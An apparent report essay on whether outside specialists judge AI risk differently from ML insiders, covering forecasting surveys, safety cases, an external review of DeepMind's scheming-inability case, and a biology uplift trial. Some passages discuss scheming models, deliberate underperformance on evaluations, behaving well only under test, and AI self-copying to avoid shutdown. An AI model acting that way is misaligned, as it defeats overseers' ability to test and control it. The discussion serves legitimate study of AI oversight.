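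By spring 2026, superforecasters expected some milestones sooner than experts did, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Assuming that AI will this century outperform 90th-percentile professionals at nearly all the non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation, the median superforecaster expected this in 2047 and the median expert in 2050. The superforecasters' median was 2028 and the experts' 2030 for AI that succeeds 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. Panellists also rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale that goes up to 10. Over nine months, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the gap.

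Superforecasters and experts also give similar forecasts of harm. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert gave 62% and the median member of the public 35%. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that in June and July, when the questions were about AI's benefits, both experts and superforecasters expected American chatbot users to value a month's access at about $450.

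This convergence has at least two possible explanations. The superforecasters may have learned from the same events as everyone else, such as AI models beating expectations. Or some of them may have moved towards the experts out of deference, since LEAP lets participants compare their forecasts with other people's once the institute publishes the results. The published averages aren't enough to separate the two explanations. The first survey is the best evidence of what each group thought before it could see the others' answers.

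### Economists on what powerful AI would do

LEAP's questions are mostly about how far and how fast AI will develop and spread. An economist's training ought to matter more for predicting the effects. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The survey took eight hours on average.

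Respondents gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, with rapid progress meaning that AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. They then forecast the American economy in 2030 and 2050, both overall and under each scenario. Unlike ordinary surveys, this design separates disagreement about how capable AI will become from disagreement about what very capable AI would do to the economy.

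The groups had similar views on how likely rapid AI progress is. Economists gave the rapid scenario an average probability of 14.0%, superforecasters 12.6% and the public 18.1%, and every group thought it the least likely of the three scenarios. Their median economic forecasts were also similar, except when they were asked to assume rapid progress.

| Group | Annual growth, 2045–49, overall forecast | Annual growth, 2045–49, if AI progress is rapid | Share of adults in the labour force in 2050, if AI progress is rapid |
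|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 54.6% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 57.7% |

The gap between economists' and AI experts' forecasts of growth under rapid progress was 1.8 percentage points, which is small beside the economists' own uncertainty. Their typical range for the same figure ran from 1% to 7%, with a one-in-ten chance of a figure below that range and the same chance of one above it. The gap is still large in economic terms, and it is the sort of difference people hope to get by consulting a second profession. An economy growing at 3.5% a year doubles in about 20 years, while one growing at 5.3% doubles in about 13.

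Karger and colleagues conclude that the differences between groups are small compared with the disagreement within them. They also find that most of the experts' disagreement about the long-run economy comes from what very capable AI would do. The economist Tom Cunningham had argued the reverse in 2025, that forecasters mostly agree on the economics and disagree about whether such AI will arrive.

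Two people who agree completely about the technology can still disagree more about the economy than two people who expect quite different technology. In a simplified example, an economist gives rapid progress a 14% chance and expects growth of 3.5% if it happens and 2.3% if it doesn't, which makes their overall forecast just under 2.5%. Doubling the chance of rapid progress to 28% raises the forecast by less than 0.2 percentage points. Leaving the chance at 14% but adopting the AI experts' growth figure of 5.3% raises the forecast by 0.25 points.

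In their written reasons, the economists pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity measurably. They also cited an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of energy, chips and data centres. Arguments like these could help an AI oversight body judge how much harm would follow from a dangerous capability, because the effects of a new hacking tool also depend on who adopts it and how quickly others adjust. But Karger and colleagues asked about growth and jobs, so the result may not carry over to cyberattacks or pandemics. Economists also disagree so much among themselves that a panel with only one may get an opinion far from the profession's average.

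### Who agrees to join an AI panel

Economists who answer long surveys about AI are not typical economists. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 economists and AI experts, and 147 (about 3%) finished the survey. Of the 69 economists in the final sample, 24 came from the group that works on AI, 43 from the group that works on growth and technological change, and only two from the group of well-known economists, such as Nobel laureates. Participants were younger, less cited and more often European than those invited. When Karger and colleagues adjusted for experience and region, the main results barely changed.

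LEAP has a similar problem. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, made up 14% of its invited experts but 28% of respondents. Many members of the movement work on AI risk. Staff of the top AI laboratories made up 18% of those invited but only 8% of respondents. Again, adjusting for these differences barely changed the results, but no adjustment can correct for traits that nobody recorded, such as how much an economist had read about AI before being invited.

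An economist who volunteers for eight hours of AI forecasting probably takes the subject seriously and may follow the same research as the computer scientists. Both surveys could therefore understate how far economists in general differ from computer scientists. This matters less for hiring, because oversight bodies also choose among people who apply, and an economist who thinks AI is a fad is unlikely to want the job. The surveys may still be a fairly good guide to the economists who would apply.

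### The 2022 tournament

The groups disagreed much more in the institute's earlier study, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. In the tournament, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast threats to humanity from AI, nuclear war, climate change and pandemics. Participants first forecast alone, then discussed the questions within their own group, and later worked in mixed teams. They could win prizes for accuracy and for persuasive arguments.

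The tournament's original report, *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), gives the final forecasts. The median AI specialist saw a 12% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, and a 3% chance that it would cause human extinction. The median superforecaster put these at about 2.1% and 0.38%. Even after months of discussion, with money at stake for persuading others, the specialists' figures were six to eight times as high.

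The superforecasters did not defer to people who knew far more about AI. But they were under unusually little pressure to defer, because the institute had invited them for their forecasting records and they did not depend on the specialists for their next job. A biologist who joins a machine-learning team has neither advantage.

The gap may also have had more to do with community than profession. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. People who already fear AI are more likely to become specialists in its risks, so a survey of those specialists will find a lot of fear. In 2026 the institute asked LEAP's panellists about a catastrophe of the same size. The median expert gave a 2% chance by 2100 if AI progresses slowly and 10% if it progresses rapidly. The institute's summary gives no matching figures for superforecasters,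 so it does not show whether the gap has closed.

Nobody can score the tournament's forecasts about 2100 yet, but on 38 shorter-term questions that resolved by mid-2025, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters did so by more. They gave an average probability of 9.7% to the AI outcomes that occurred, compared with 24.6% for the experts, according to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*. These outcomes were scores on three tests of knowledge, reading and mathematics, and a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, to which the superforecasters had given 2.3% and the experts 8.6%.

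On AI progress, the outsiders held an independent view but were less accurate. Adding them to a panel would not have helped, because both groups erred in the same direction. An equal mix of the two groups would have given these outcomes a probability of about 17%, worse than the experts alone. However, four outcomes are a small sample, and they amount to little more than one test because they all depended on language models improving faster than expected. They are also little evidence of who is right about catastrophe, since a person can expect AI to master mathematics quickly and still think it will never kill anyone.

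Other evidence suggests that people with very different long-term views can make short-term forecasts about equally well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared people who expected human-level machine intelligence by 2030 with people who expected it later. The second group predicted AI progress in 2025 slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

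### An attempt to find the source of the disagreement

The institute followed the tournament with an adversarial collaboration, a study in which people who disagree work together to find out why. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) brought together 22 people with opposing views. The concerned side, all specialists in the field, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptical side, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Because the researchers chose people for their disagreement, this gap doesn't measure how far apart specialists and superforecasters are in general.

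The participants looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds. They wanted ones that would resolve by 2030 and bring the two sides closer together. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Even that question would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap. Neither side moved much towards the other during the study.

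That is discouraging for anyone who hopes better testing will settle such arguments, since an AI oversight body might run this kind of test. The two sides disagreed mostly about how to reason from limited evidence. The sceptics wanted strong evidence before accepting a large departure from history, while the concerned group gave more weight to arguments about what very capable systems would do. Their forecasts were much closer when the question covered the next thousand years and a wider set of harms, including a collapse in population or in human well-being. The sceptics then put the chance of a severely bad outcome from AI at 30%, and the concerned group at 40%.

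## What do safety engineers from aviation and nuclear power judge differently?

The sceptical and concerned forecasters in the 2024 study could not agree on what to conclude about AI from limited evidence. In that situation, engineers who work on reactors and aircraft follow a professional rule of treating a system as unsafe until someone makes a convincing safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a given use.

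AI researchers have recently started to write safety cases too. Google DeepMind and Anthropic refer to them in their safety policies, and the AI Security Institute made them a research topic in 2024. But in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) of the University of York argue that AI safety cases have borrowed the name from safety engineering and left out much of the method. They write from the standpoint of safety assurance, the engineering discipline that establishes and documents confidence in the safety of aircraft, reactors and similar systems. Because they criticise particular documents by AI alignment researchers, readers can compare how the two groups judge the same question.

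### How a safety case works

Britain's nuclear industry introduced the first formal safety cases in 1965. Traditionally, manufacturers had demonstrated that a design was safe by showing that it followed the rules. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led people to question that approach, because it gave companies little reason to examine the safety of their own systems comprehensively. Some regulators in nuclear power, petrochemicals and rail now have to approve a safety case before granting a licence.

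Engineers start by describing the system and where it will operate. They then list the hazards, or potential sources of harm, and estimate the risk from each by combining how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) reproduces civil aviation's grid of five likelihood levels and five severity levels, which requires worse outcomes to be rarer.

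Safety engineers prefer to eliminate a hazard through design. Where that is impossible, they make the harm less likely or less severe, and a designated risk owner decides whether to accept the remaining risk. British regulators expect this risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means the operator must keep adding protections until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

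Engineers combine this work in a safety case. Its main claim, for example that a reactor is acceptably safe to run at full power, rests on narrower claims, which rest on evidence such as test results, calculations and inspection records. At each step, engineers must state why the lower items are enough to establish the higher one. They usually draw the result as a diagram. By 2014 about three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in one such format, Goal Structuring Notation. Engineers start the safety case at the design stage and keep working on it until the system goes out of service.

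Engineers want all this because testing alone can't establish very low risks. Buhl and colleagues give an example of a possible limit for AI, under which the chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people must be below one in 10 million per year. If a system runs for n years without such an event, we can be 95% confident only that the yearly rate is below about 3/n. Testing would therefore need about 30 million years without such an event.

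Safety engineers work out the risk of an accident from the failure rates of the parts. Suppose a reactor has two cooling pumps, each of which fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together once in a million times. But if 5% of each pump's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as a flood, they fail together about once in 20,000 times, or about 50 times as often. Safety engineers therefore spend much of their time looking for shared causes. The same reasoning applies to a panel of overseers whose errors correlate, so these engineers may find the argument for mixed panels familiar.

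There is little evidence that safety cases prevent accidents. Buhl and colleagues make this point, citing a 2021 paper led by Habli, one of the three York critics, but they add that most practitioners consider the method effective. An AI oversight body that adopted safety cases would be relying more on professional experience than on measured results.

### A single decision or a whole lifetime

The York critics object first to timing. Clymer and colleagues define a safety case as covering a "deployment window", the period when a system operates in a particular setting, and focus on the decision to deploy. Feakins and colleagues think this reduces the argument to a report that the developer looked for problems at the end and found none. They point out that an aircraft engine is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that firing birds into it is one late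 check among many.

A safety case covering an AI system's whole lifetime would address design decisions such as which training data to use and whether to adopt a design that hides the model's reasoning. It would also cover the organisation that builds the model and what happens after release.

This objection applies more to some papers than to others. Buhl and colleagues call the safety case a living document and tell developers to start it during design and update it after release when something changes, such as when someone finds a new way around the safeguards. Clymer and colleagues want auditors to monitor systems continuously and revoke approval if the argument stops holding. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that some of the literature mentions these practices, but say it gives little detail. The disagreement is partly about emphasis, but emphasis affects which evidence exists. For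 example, a developer who starts the safety case a month before release can't record, at the time of the decision, why the team rejected a safer training method.

Clymer and colleagues suggest turning parts of safety cases into fixed standards where possible. The York critics' related complaint, that safety cases are meant to be flexible, is weaker. Established industries use both safety cases and fixed standards, and the critics themselves recommend developing AI equivalents of the carmakers' safety standards.

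### The argument over risk cases

In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official review, by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the main dangers. Haddon-Cave thought the name "safety case" encouraged people to try to prove that the aircraft was safe, and proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases", which would focus on what could go wrong.

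Clymer and colleagues applied this idea to AI, recommending that regulators read a risk case by independent experts alongside the developer's safety case. The International AI Safety Report, which many governments support, has since cited the recommendation. Feakins and colleagues object that authorities including Britain's Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them, and that Haddon-Cave meant risk cases to replace safety cases rather than accompany them.

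The history is useful, and someone from safety assurance was more likely to know it. But the critics do not explain why the ministry rejected risk cases, so a reader cannot tell whether its reasons apply to AI. The proposal also differs from Haddon-Cave's because it assigns the second document to a rival team. Similarly, safety assurance guidance already encourages reviewers to write "counter-cases", arguments that a safety case fails, and the engineer Nancy Leveson has long advised reviewers to try to show that a system is dangerous. The two schools are therefore closer on this point than the York paper suggests.

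### One claim, treated both ways

The second York objection is about missing arguments, and its example comes from a 2024 paper by Goemans, Buhl and colleagues. *Safety case template for frontier AI* sets out how a developer could argue that a model adds no unacceptable cyber risk because it isn't capable enough. Four of the paper's seven authors worked at an oversight body, the AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute.

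The template divides cyber risk into conventional attacks and novel ones, which are AI-enabled attacks unlike any known attack. For conventional attacks, it specifies who might attack, how, and what they might target. One example is an amateur looking for weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The developer chooses test tasks that represent this work, measures how well people of different skill levels do on them, and then checks whether the model could raise the amateur to a higher level. The template gives an argument for each step and lists ways the argument could fail, such as the tests being unrepresentative or the developer not trying hard enough to bring out what the model can do.

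Tests can't cover attacks that nobody has imagined, so for novel attacks the template relies on evidence that the developer monitors for new threats, has a procedure for revising the safety case, and has an emergency plan for taking the model offline. The diagram attaches this evidence directly to a claim that the York critics quote as "This AI System poses no risk of novel Cyberattack". They object that evidence can't support a claim without an argument that explains the connection.

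Goemans and colleagues explain their reasoning in the accompanying text, but writing out the argument missing from the diagram exposes a real problem. At most, monitoring and an emergency plan show that the developer would notice a novel attack and respond before it did unacceptable damage, not that novel attacks pose no risk.

Feakins and colleagues do not rewrite the claim, but the method they apply to other hazards suggests how a safety engineer would. The engineer would first define the hazardous event, perhaps as the model giving an attacker a method that defenders cannot recognise in time. The engineer would then ask what the developer had done during training to make this less likely, who would have access to the model, and what would happen after release. The developer would end up claiming only that it had reduced the risk from novel attacks as far as reasonably practicable.

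The engineer would also ask how long detection and withdrawal take. If the developer expects to detect a new kind of attack within three days and needs another day to withdraw the model, it has to show that an attack could not do unacceptable damage in four days. That would be hard to show, since the NotPetya attack of 2017 crippled companies around the world within hours. If the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that define it, withdrawal is impossible and the argument fails.

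Goemans and colleagues saw this weakness, as a safety engineer would. They list the risk that harm could occur before monitoring catches it as a "defeater", a reason why the claim might be false, and leave it for a full safety case to address. An alignment researcher can publish a template with the defeater unresolved, but a safety engineer reviewing a real system would refuse to accept the claim until someone had resolved it.

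The rest of the template has quickly become outdated. Leading models can now complete the AI Security Institute's corporate-network attack, so a developer would struggle to argue that such models are too weak to help an amateur.

### The alignment researchers' reply

The papers being criticized contain a good answer to much of this. Buhl and colleagues note that frontier AI systems are opaque, change rapidly, have an open-ended range of uses and lack standard designs. The calculation for the two pumps works because engineers know how often pumps fail and what the pumps are for. Nobody has a comparable figure for how often a language model will help an attacker, and the figure would change with the next model and the next group of users. Goemans and colleagues chose a qualitative limit on risk because they thought a numerical one would suggest a precision that nobody could yet achieve.

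The illustrative limits in this literature show how unsettled the question is. Clymer and colleagues mention a 0.1% chance of catastrophe per deployment window. If that window were a year, the limit would be 10,000 times as high as Buhl and colleagues' example, though the two papers define the harm differently.

The complaint about timing has less force against early AI safety cases, which mostly rely on inability arguments, meaning arguments that a model could not cause a catastrophe even without safeguards. If a model is that weak, it hardly matters how carefully the developer built it. Clymer and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, an early language model that was unlikely to cause a catastrophe whatever anyone did with it. The complaint gains force as models improve. Both Clymer and colleagues and Buhl and colleagues expect developers to need other arguments once models have dangerous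 capabilities, for example that safeguards will contain the models or that the models reliably behave well. How the developer trained the model then matters a great deal.

Another difference is that pumps fail by accident, while much of the risk from AI comes from people who look for ways round the safeguards, and possibly from models that behave well only when they recognise a test. Safety engineers have less experience with such opponents than security specialists do. Feakins and colleagues themselves cite work on the large differences between safety and security, though they use it to criticise an AI researcher for combining the two.

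They also concede that many of their field's quantitative methods may not work well for AI. Their worked example sets out controls during development, at deployment and afterwards for two hazards, which are help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and a model that hides its real aims. For instance, developers can't remove all the weapons-related information from training data, so they train the model to refuse dangerous requests. They then add a second method in case the first fails, and decide whether to accept side effects such as a tendency to flatter users. This gives an inspector a clear record of who decided what. But the evidence comes from the same AI research that the alignment researchers use, and it doesn't include the missing failure rates.

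The two schools agree, at least in principle, on the burden of proof. Buhl and colleagues write that developers shouldn't deploy sufficiently advanced systems until they can make an adequate safety case. In Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, Ryan Greenblatt doubts that companies would obey such a rule, and argues that a company that couldn't make a good safety case would very probably write a bad one and carry on. Greenblatt also thinks that having to argue for safety would bias the researchers who wrote the case, and would rather have companies publish the strongest evidence on both sides, with comments from independent experts.

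Greenblatt discusses the objection that "there is no compelling evidence of danger" sounds like permission to proceed, while "the company cannot show that this is safe" sounds like a reason to stop. Safety engineers are used to the second standard, but they usually work under regulators who can withhold a licence. If an engineer at the AI Security Institute refused to accept a safety case, the company could still release the model.

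### A review of a real safety case

The York paper deals mostly with templates and proposals. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) applies standard assurance methods to an argument Google DeepMind published about one of its own models, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months. Their combined expertise covered safety assurance, AI governance, machine learning and AI testing, which is close to the mixed panel that supporters of outside recruitment have in mind.

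DeepMind argued that a scheming model, one that covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend, could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of the most skilled humans and an adequate understanding of its own situation. It then used test results to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have both.

The reviewers began with questions that come before any test result. They could not find a definition of severe harm, so they defined it as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. They could not tell whether "the model" included the tools and memory that staff might connect to it. DeepMind said the argument covered internal deployment, but the reviewers did not know whether that meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. DeepMind also had not published a hazard analysis or an account of how its development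 process contributed to safety.

They also disputed the premise that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In 2012, a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Neither accident required stealth. The Knight Capital loss is below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold, but the CrowdStrike accident shows that one bad change can get past normal checks and do severe harm.

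The reviewers thought DeepMind's test results were moderately good evidence that the model did badly on the chosen tasks, but only weak evidence that it lacked the dangerous abilities in real use. They also worried that the model might have deliberately underperformed. Machine-learning insiders regularly raise both points, and Goemans and colleagues had discussed underperformance in 2024. The reviewers' questions about the system's boundaries, its surroundings and the development process come more from safety engineering. This is some evidence that assurance specialists find different faults, although nobody gave the same document to a panel of insiders for comparison.

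The review has limits, which Barrett and colleagues mostly acknowledge. They judged the document by the standard for a deployment decision without knowing whether DeepMind had used it to make one, and DeepMind may have had a hazard analysis that it did not publish. They had little contact with the company. They also say the gaps reflect the state of the field more than any failing specific to DeepMind.

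### A fighter pilot at the road safety regulator

Missy Cummings brought this kind of background to a regulator. She was one of the US Navy's first female fighter pilots and later became a professor at Duke University, specialising in human factors, the study of how people work with machines and make mistakes with them. In October 2021 she became senior adviser for safety at the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator.

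By then Cummings was a prominent critic of partly automated cars. She argued that drivers who only have to supervise a machine soon stop paying attention, a problem aviation had already seen with autopilots. She also argued that systems based on machine learning fail in ways their designers do not foresee. Her research group had tested three Tesla Model 3s and found that they warned inattentive drivers inconsistently. A machine-learning engineer might judge such a car mainly by how often its software makes a mistake, but Cummings judged the car and the driver together. Software that rarely failed could still be dangerous if it led the driver to stop paying attention.

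Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said her record was "extremely biased against Tesla", and thousands of people signed a petition against the appointment. Critics also pointed out that she had been a director of Veoneer, which sold driver-assistance technology. According to press reports at the time, she had to stay out of decisions about Tesla, so the regulator lost her advice on the company whose cars she had studied most closely. Other oversight bodies could face the same problem, because outside recruits with strong public views on a company's products are the least likely to defer and the easiest to accuse of bias.

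It is hard to show that her appointment changed much. Before she arrived, NHTSA had already ordered companies to report crashes involving automated systems (June 2021) and opened an investigation into Tesla's Autopilot (August 2021). She left after little more than a year. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen the checks on drivers' attention, the kind of remedy she favoured, but the US accident investigation board had been calling for better checks since 2017.

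Cummings seems to have kept her own judgement. In a 2023 article for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, she argued that self-driving cars replace the errors of drivers with the errors of programmers, and that maintaining an AI system matters as much as creating it. The York critics make much the same point about safety cases. But at NHTSA she was one of the people who knew most about AI, so her experience is weak evidence of whether a safety engineer at an AI oversight body would defer to machine-learning specialists who knew more about the subject. The seismologist on Japan's nuclear regulator is a closer parallel.

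### How far the analogies carry over

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Most of the themes concern weapons, treaties and rivalry between states, on which a reactor engineer has no special authority. A smaller, newer group of works looks at domestic safety regulation, including that of nuclear power and aviation. Its main recommendations are that developers show in advance that risks are below a set limit, that an external body oversee the whole life of a system, and that companies report accidents and near misses.

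Hatz found this group fairly optimistic about adapting such methods, probably in part because the review included only works that used the nuclear example to make recommendations for AI. Someone who had looked at nuclear regulation and found nothing useful would have been less likely to be included.

The works also list many differences between AI and nuclear technology. AI is software, which is harder to track than uranium. Private companies lead its development, whereas governments controlled early nuclear technology, and experts disagree more about the danger. Hatz argues that even a failed analogy can be useful, because we learn from finding out why a nuclear policy would not work for AI. That is fair for researchers collecting ideas, but an engineer who has to approve a model next week needs to know which habits from their old field still apply.

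Safety engineers' habit of examining the organisation as well as the product probably does carry over to AI. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes how some people at NASA and its contractors knew about the faulty seals that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, but the organisation had come to treat warning signs as normal. It also describes how Boeing argued that a new subsystem on the 737 MAX was safe because a similar one had worked on a military aircraft. The subsystem differed in important ways that Boeing did not explain to pilots, and fatal accidents followed. An AI company could make the same mistake by relying on last year's test results for a model with new tools, and the test scores alone would not reveal it.

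The four authors work at the Naval Postgraduate School, Google Research and two universities, and none lists an affiliation with an airline, aircraft maker or nuclear operator. So people can learn the lessons of aviation accidents without having worked in aviation, which weakens the case for hiring engineers just for their ideas. There is a stronger case for hiring them for skills that take years of practice, such as noticing that a document leaves out a hazard.

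Some of these engineers' habits could mislead them when they oversee AI. Safety rules in aviation often follow accidents, and Kroll and colleagues decline to consider catastrophes from hypothetical future AI because they think such scenarios distract from how harm arises in real systems. An overseer who took that view would be slow to act on a danger with no precedent.

The principle of reducing risk as far as reasonably practicable is also hard to apply to the worst outcomes. Feakins and colleagues note that any chance of human extinction seems to make the severity infinite, and suggest that the principle eases the problem by letting the risk owner stop when further protection would cost grossly more than it was worth. But if the harm is unlimited, no cost is out of proportion to it. Someone still has to decide what chance of extinction is tolerable, and they can't work that out from experience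 with reactors.

The York critics were university researchers writing a conference paper. Their critique shows that people from safety assurance can judge AI safety arguments differently from the alignment researchers who write them. It does not show that such people would hold to their judgment or persuade others as members of an oversight body. The two fields had already had some contact. Goemans and colleagues thank Robin Bloomfield, a safety-case specialist who later took part in the DeepMind review, for comments on their cyber template. They do not record what he advised, and the published version still attached its evidence on novel attacks directly to the claim.

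## What do biosecurity, cybersecurity and social science specialists add?

The safety engineers who criticised AI safety cases worked mainly with evidence that AI researchers had already produced. Biologists, security specialists and social scientists can also produce their own evidence by watching what people manage to do with a model or by working out what a model's discovery would mean outside the test. All three fields have good recent examples of this, but there is much less evidence that the specialists chose what to investigate. If a machine-learning team sets all the questions, the specialists' answers won't reveal which questions the team missed, however good those answers are.

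### 153 novices in a laboratory

A written test is the cheapest way to find out whether a chatbot could help someone make a biological weapon. Leading models have beaten experts on tests of biological knowledge and of troubleshooting laboratory procedures. But experts write the questions in technical language, and a beginner may not know what to ask or may not notice when an answer is wrong. Beginners also lack tacit knowledge, the skill people acquire by practice, such as seeing at a glance that cells are unhealthy.

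Biologists can measure this gap by putting beginners in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 153 people in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. Most were undergraduates, and nobody had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. The researchers gave 77 of them access to the web and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 access to the web alone. The models ran without their safety filters.

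Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks, which together resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial involved a harmless virus that laboratories use to carry genes into cells. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a list of goals, but no instructions or human help. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which participants had used AI, and the researchers had registered their main outcome in advance.

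That outcome was completing the three core tasks of growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI completed all three, as did five people without it. When planning the trial, the researchers assumed that AI would roughly double the completion rate, and the biology experts and superforecasters in a companion survey expected a similar effect.

| Share completing the core tasks | Web only | Web and AI |
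|---|---|---|
| Assumption when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by experts and superforecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The experts' opinions were therefore wrong in the same direction as the written tests, and only the experiment corrected them. An AI oversight body may gain much more from a biologist who has the laboratory and budget to run experiments than from one who comments on test scores.

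The models did help a little. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference was significant, at 80% compared with 63%. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Hong and colleagues later pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

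That range is wide because so few people finished. Even if the odds of completing the core tasks had doubled, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. An overseer who took "no significant difference" to mean "no danger" would be making a statistical mistake that a virologist could make as easily as a programmer.

Records of participants' activity help explain the gap between the results of the written tests and those in the laboratory. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often suggested the wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA. Participants who used the models more were no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

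The models in the trial are more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate. Participants also did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, so the trial is a poor guide to whether an amateur could complete a whole project.

Machine-learning researchers can evidently learn to run randomised trials on people too. METR ran one in 2025 and found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers by about 19%, although the programmers believed the tools had made them faster. For trials in biology, machine-learning researchers would still need biologists to choose realistic tasks and to recognise a spoiled culture.

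### Cryptographers assess a new attack

Security specialists start by considering an attacker and look for the easiest way into a system. Cryptographers come to trust a system after it has survived years of attempts to break it, and they judge its security mainly by how much computation the best known attack would need. An attack that is faster in theory may make no difference to security in practice.

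On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers, produced with unreleased Claude models, about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Some lattice problems seem too hard even for a large quantum computer, so NIST built two of its newest encryption standards on them, ML-KEM for exchanging keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures. The most prominent paper gave a quantum algorithm that, in theory, solves some of these problems much faster than anyone had thought possible.

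A new panel, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, published its view the same day. Of its 21 listed members, 19 hold posts at universities or public research institutes. The other two work at IBM Research and at the cryptography company QEDIT. None lists a leading AI laboratory as an employer, though one is also affiliated with a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies.

In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the panel concluded that the attack would need vastly more computation than older attacks on the two standards, which are themselves far beyond practical reach. The reason lies in how the standards grow. Two numbers describe this kind of lattice, the size n of each block and the number of blocks k. The running time of the new attack is roughly

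n^(poly(k) × log n)

where poly(k) is some polynomial in k. If k stays fixed while n grows, the time increases much more slowly than cryptographers had expected. But ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and become stronger by adding blocks, and k is in the exponent, where it makes the attack far more expensive. CIRG estimated that even 2^1000 quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would be far too few to break the weakest versions.

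A test of the model's mathematical ability could have shown only that it had found a valid new attack on lattice problems. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, points out that a formally verified proof does not by itself establish what the result means for security. Even an eminent theorist could overstate the result at first. Before the paper was out, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson inferred from its title that the underlying problems "can no longer be considered quantumly hard", though he noted that the algorithm was apparently impractical (Aaronson 2026, *Now It Can Be Told*). Tsai (2026), in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, quotes a later update in which Aaronson says the effect on encryption might depend strongly on whether someone can reduce the resources needed to add blocks.

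CIRG and Anthropic agreed that the attack was no practical threat and that the other three papers strengthened the case for unstructured lattices, a less efficient alternative to the type in the standards. Both also saw some reason for long-term concern, and Anthropic said the result had made it somewhat less confident in the two standards.

*Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that Anthropic had tested the attack and concluded that it could not become a real-world threat. CIRG, however, thought it reasonable to expect improvements to the attack in the near future, and left open whether they would make the standards easier to break. It advised organisations to continue moving to the new standards, choose the highest security level they could support, and combine schemes that rest on different mathematics. It also urged NIST to standardise more varied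 designs, even if these were somewhat less efficient.

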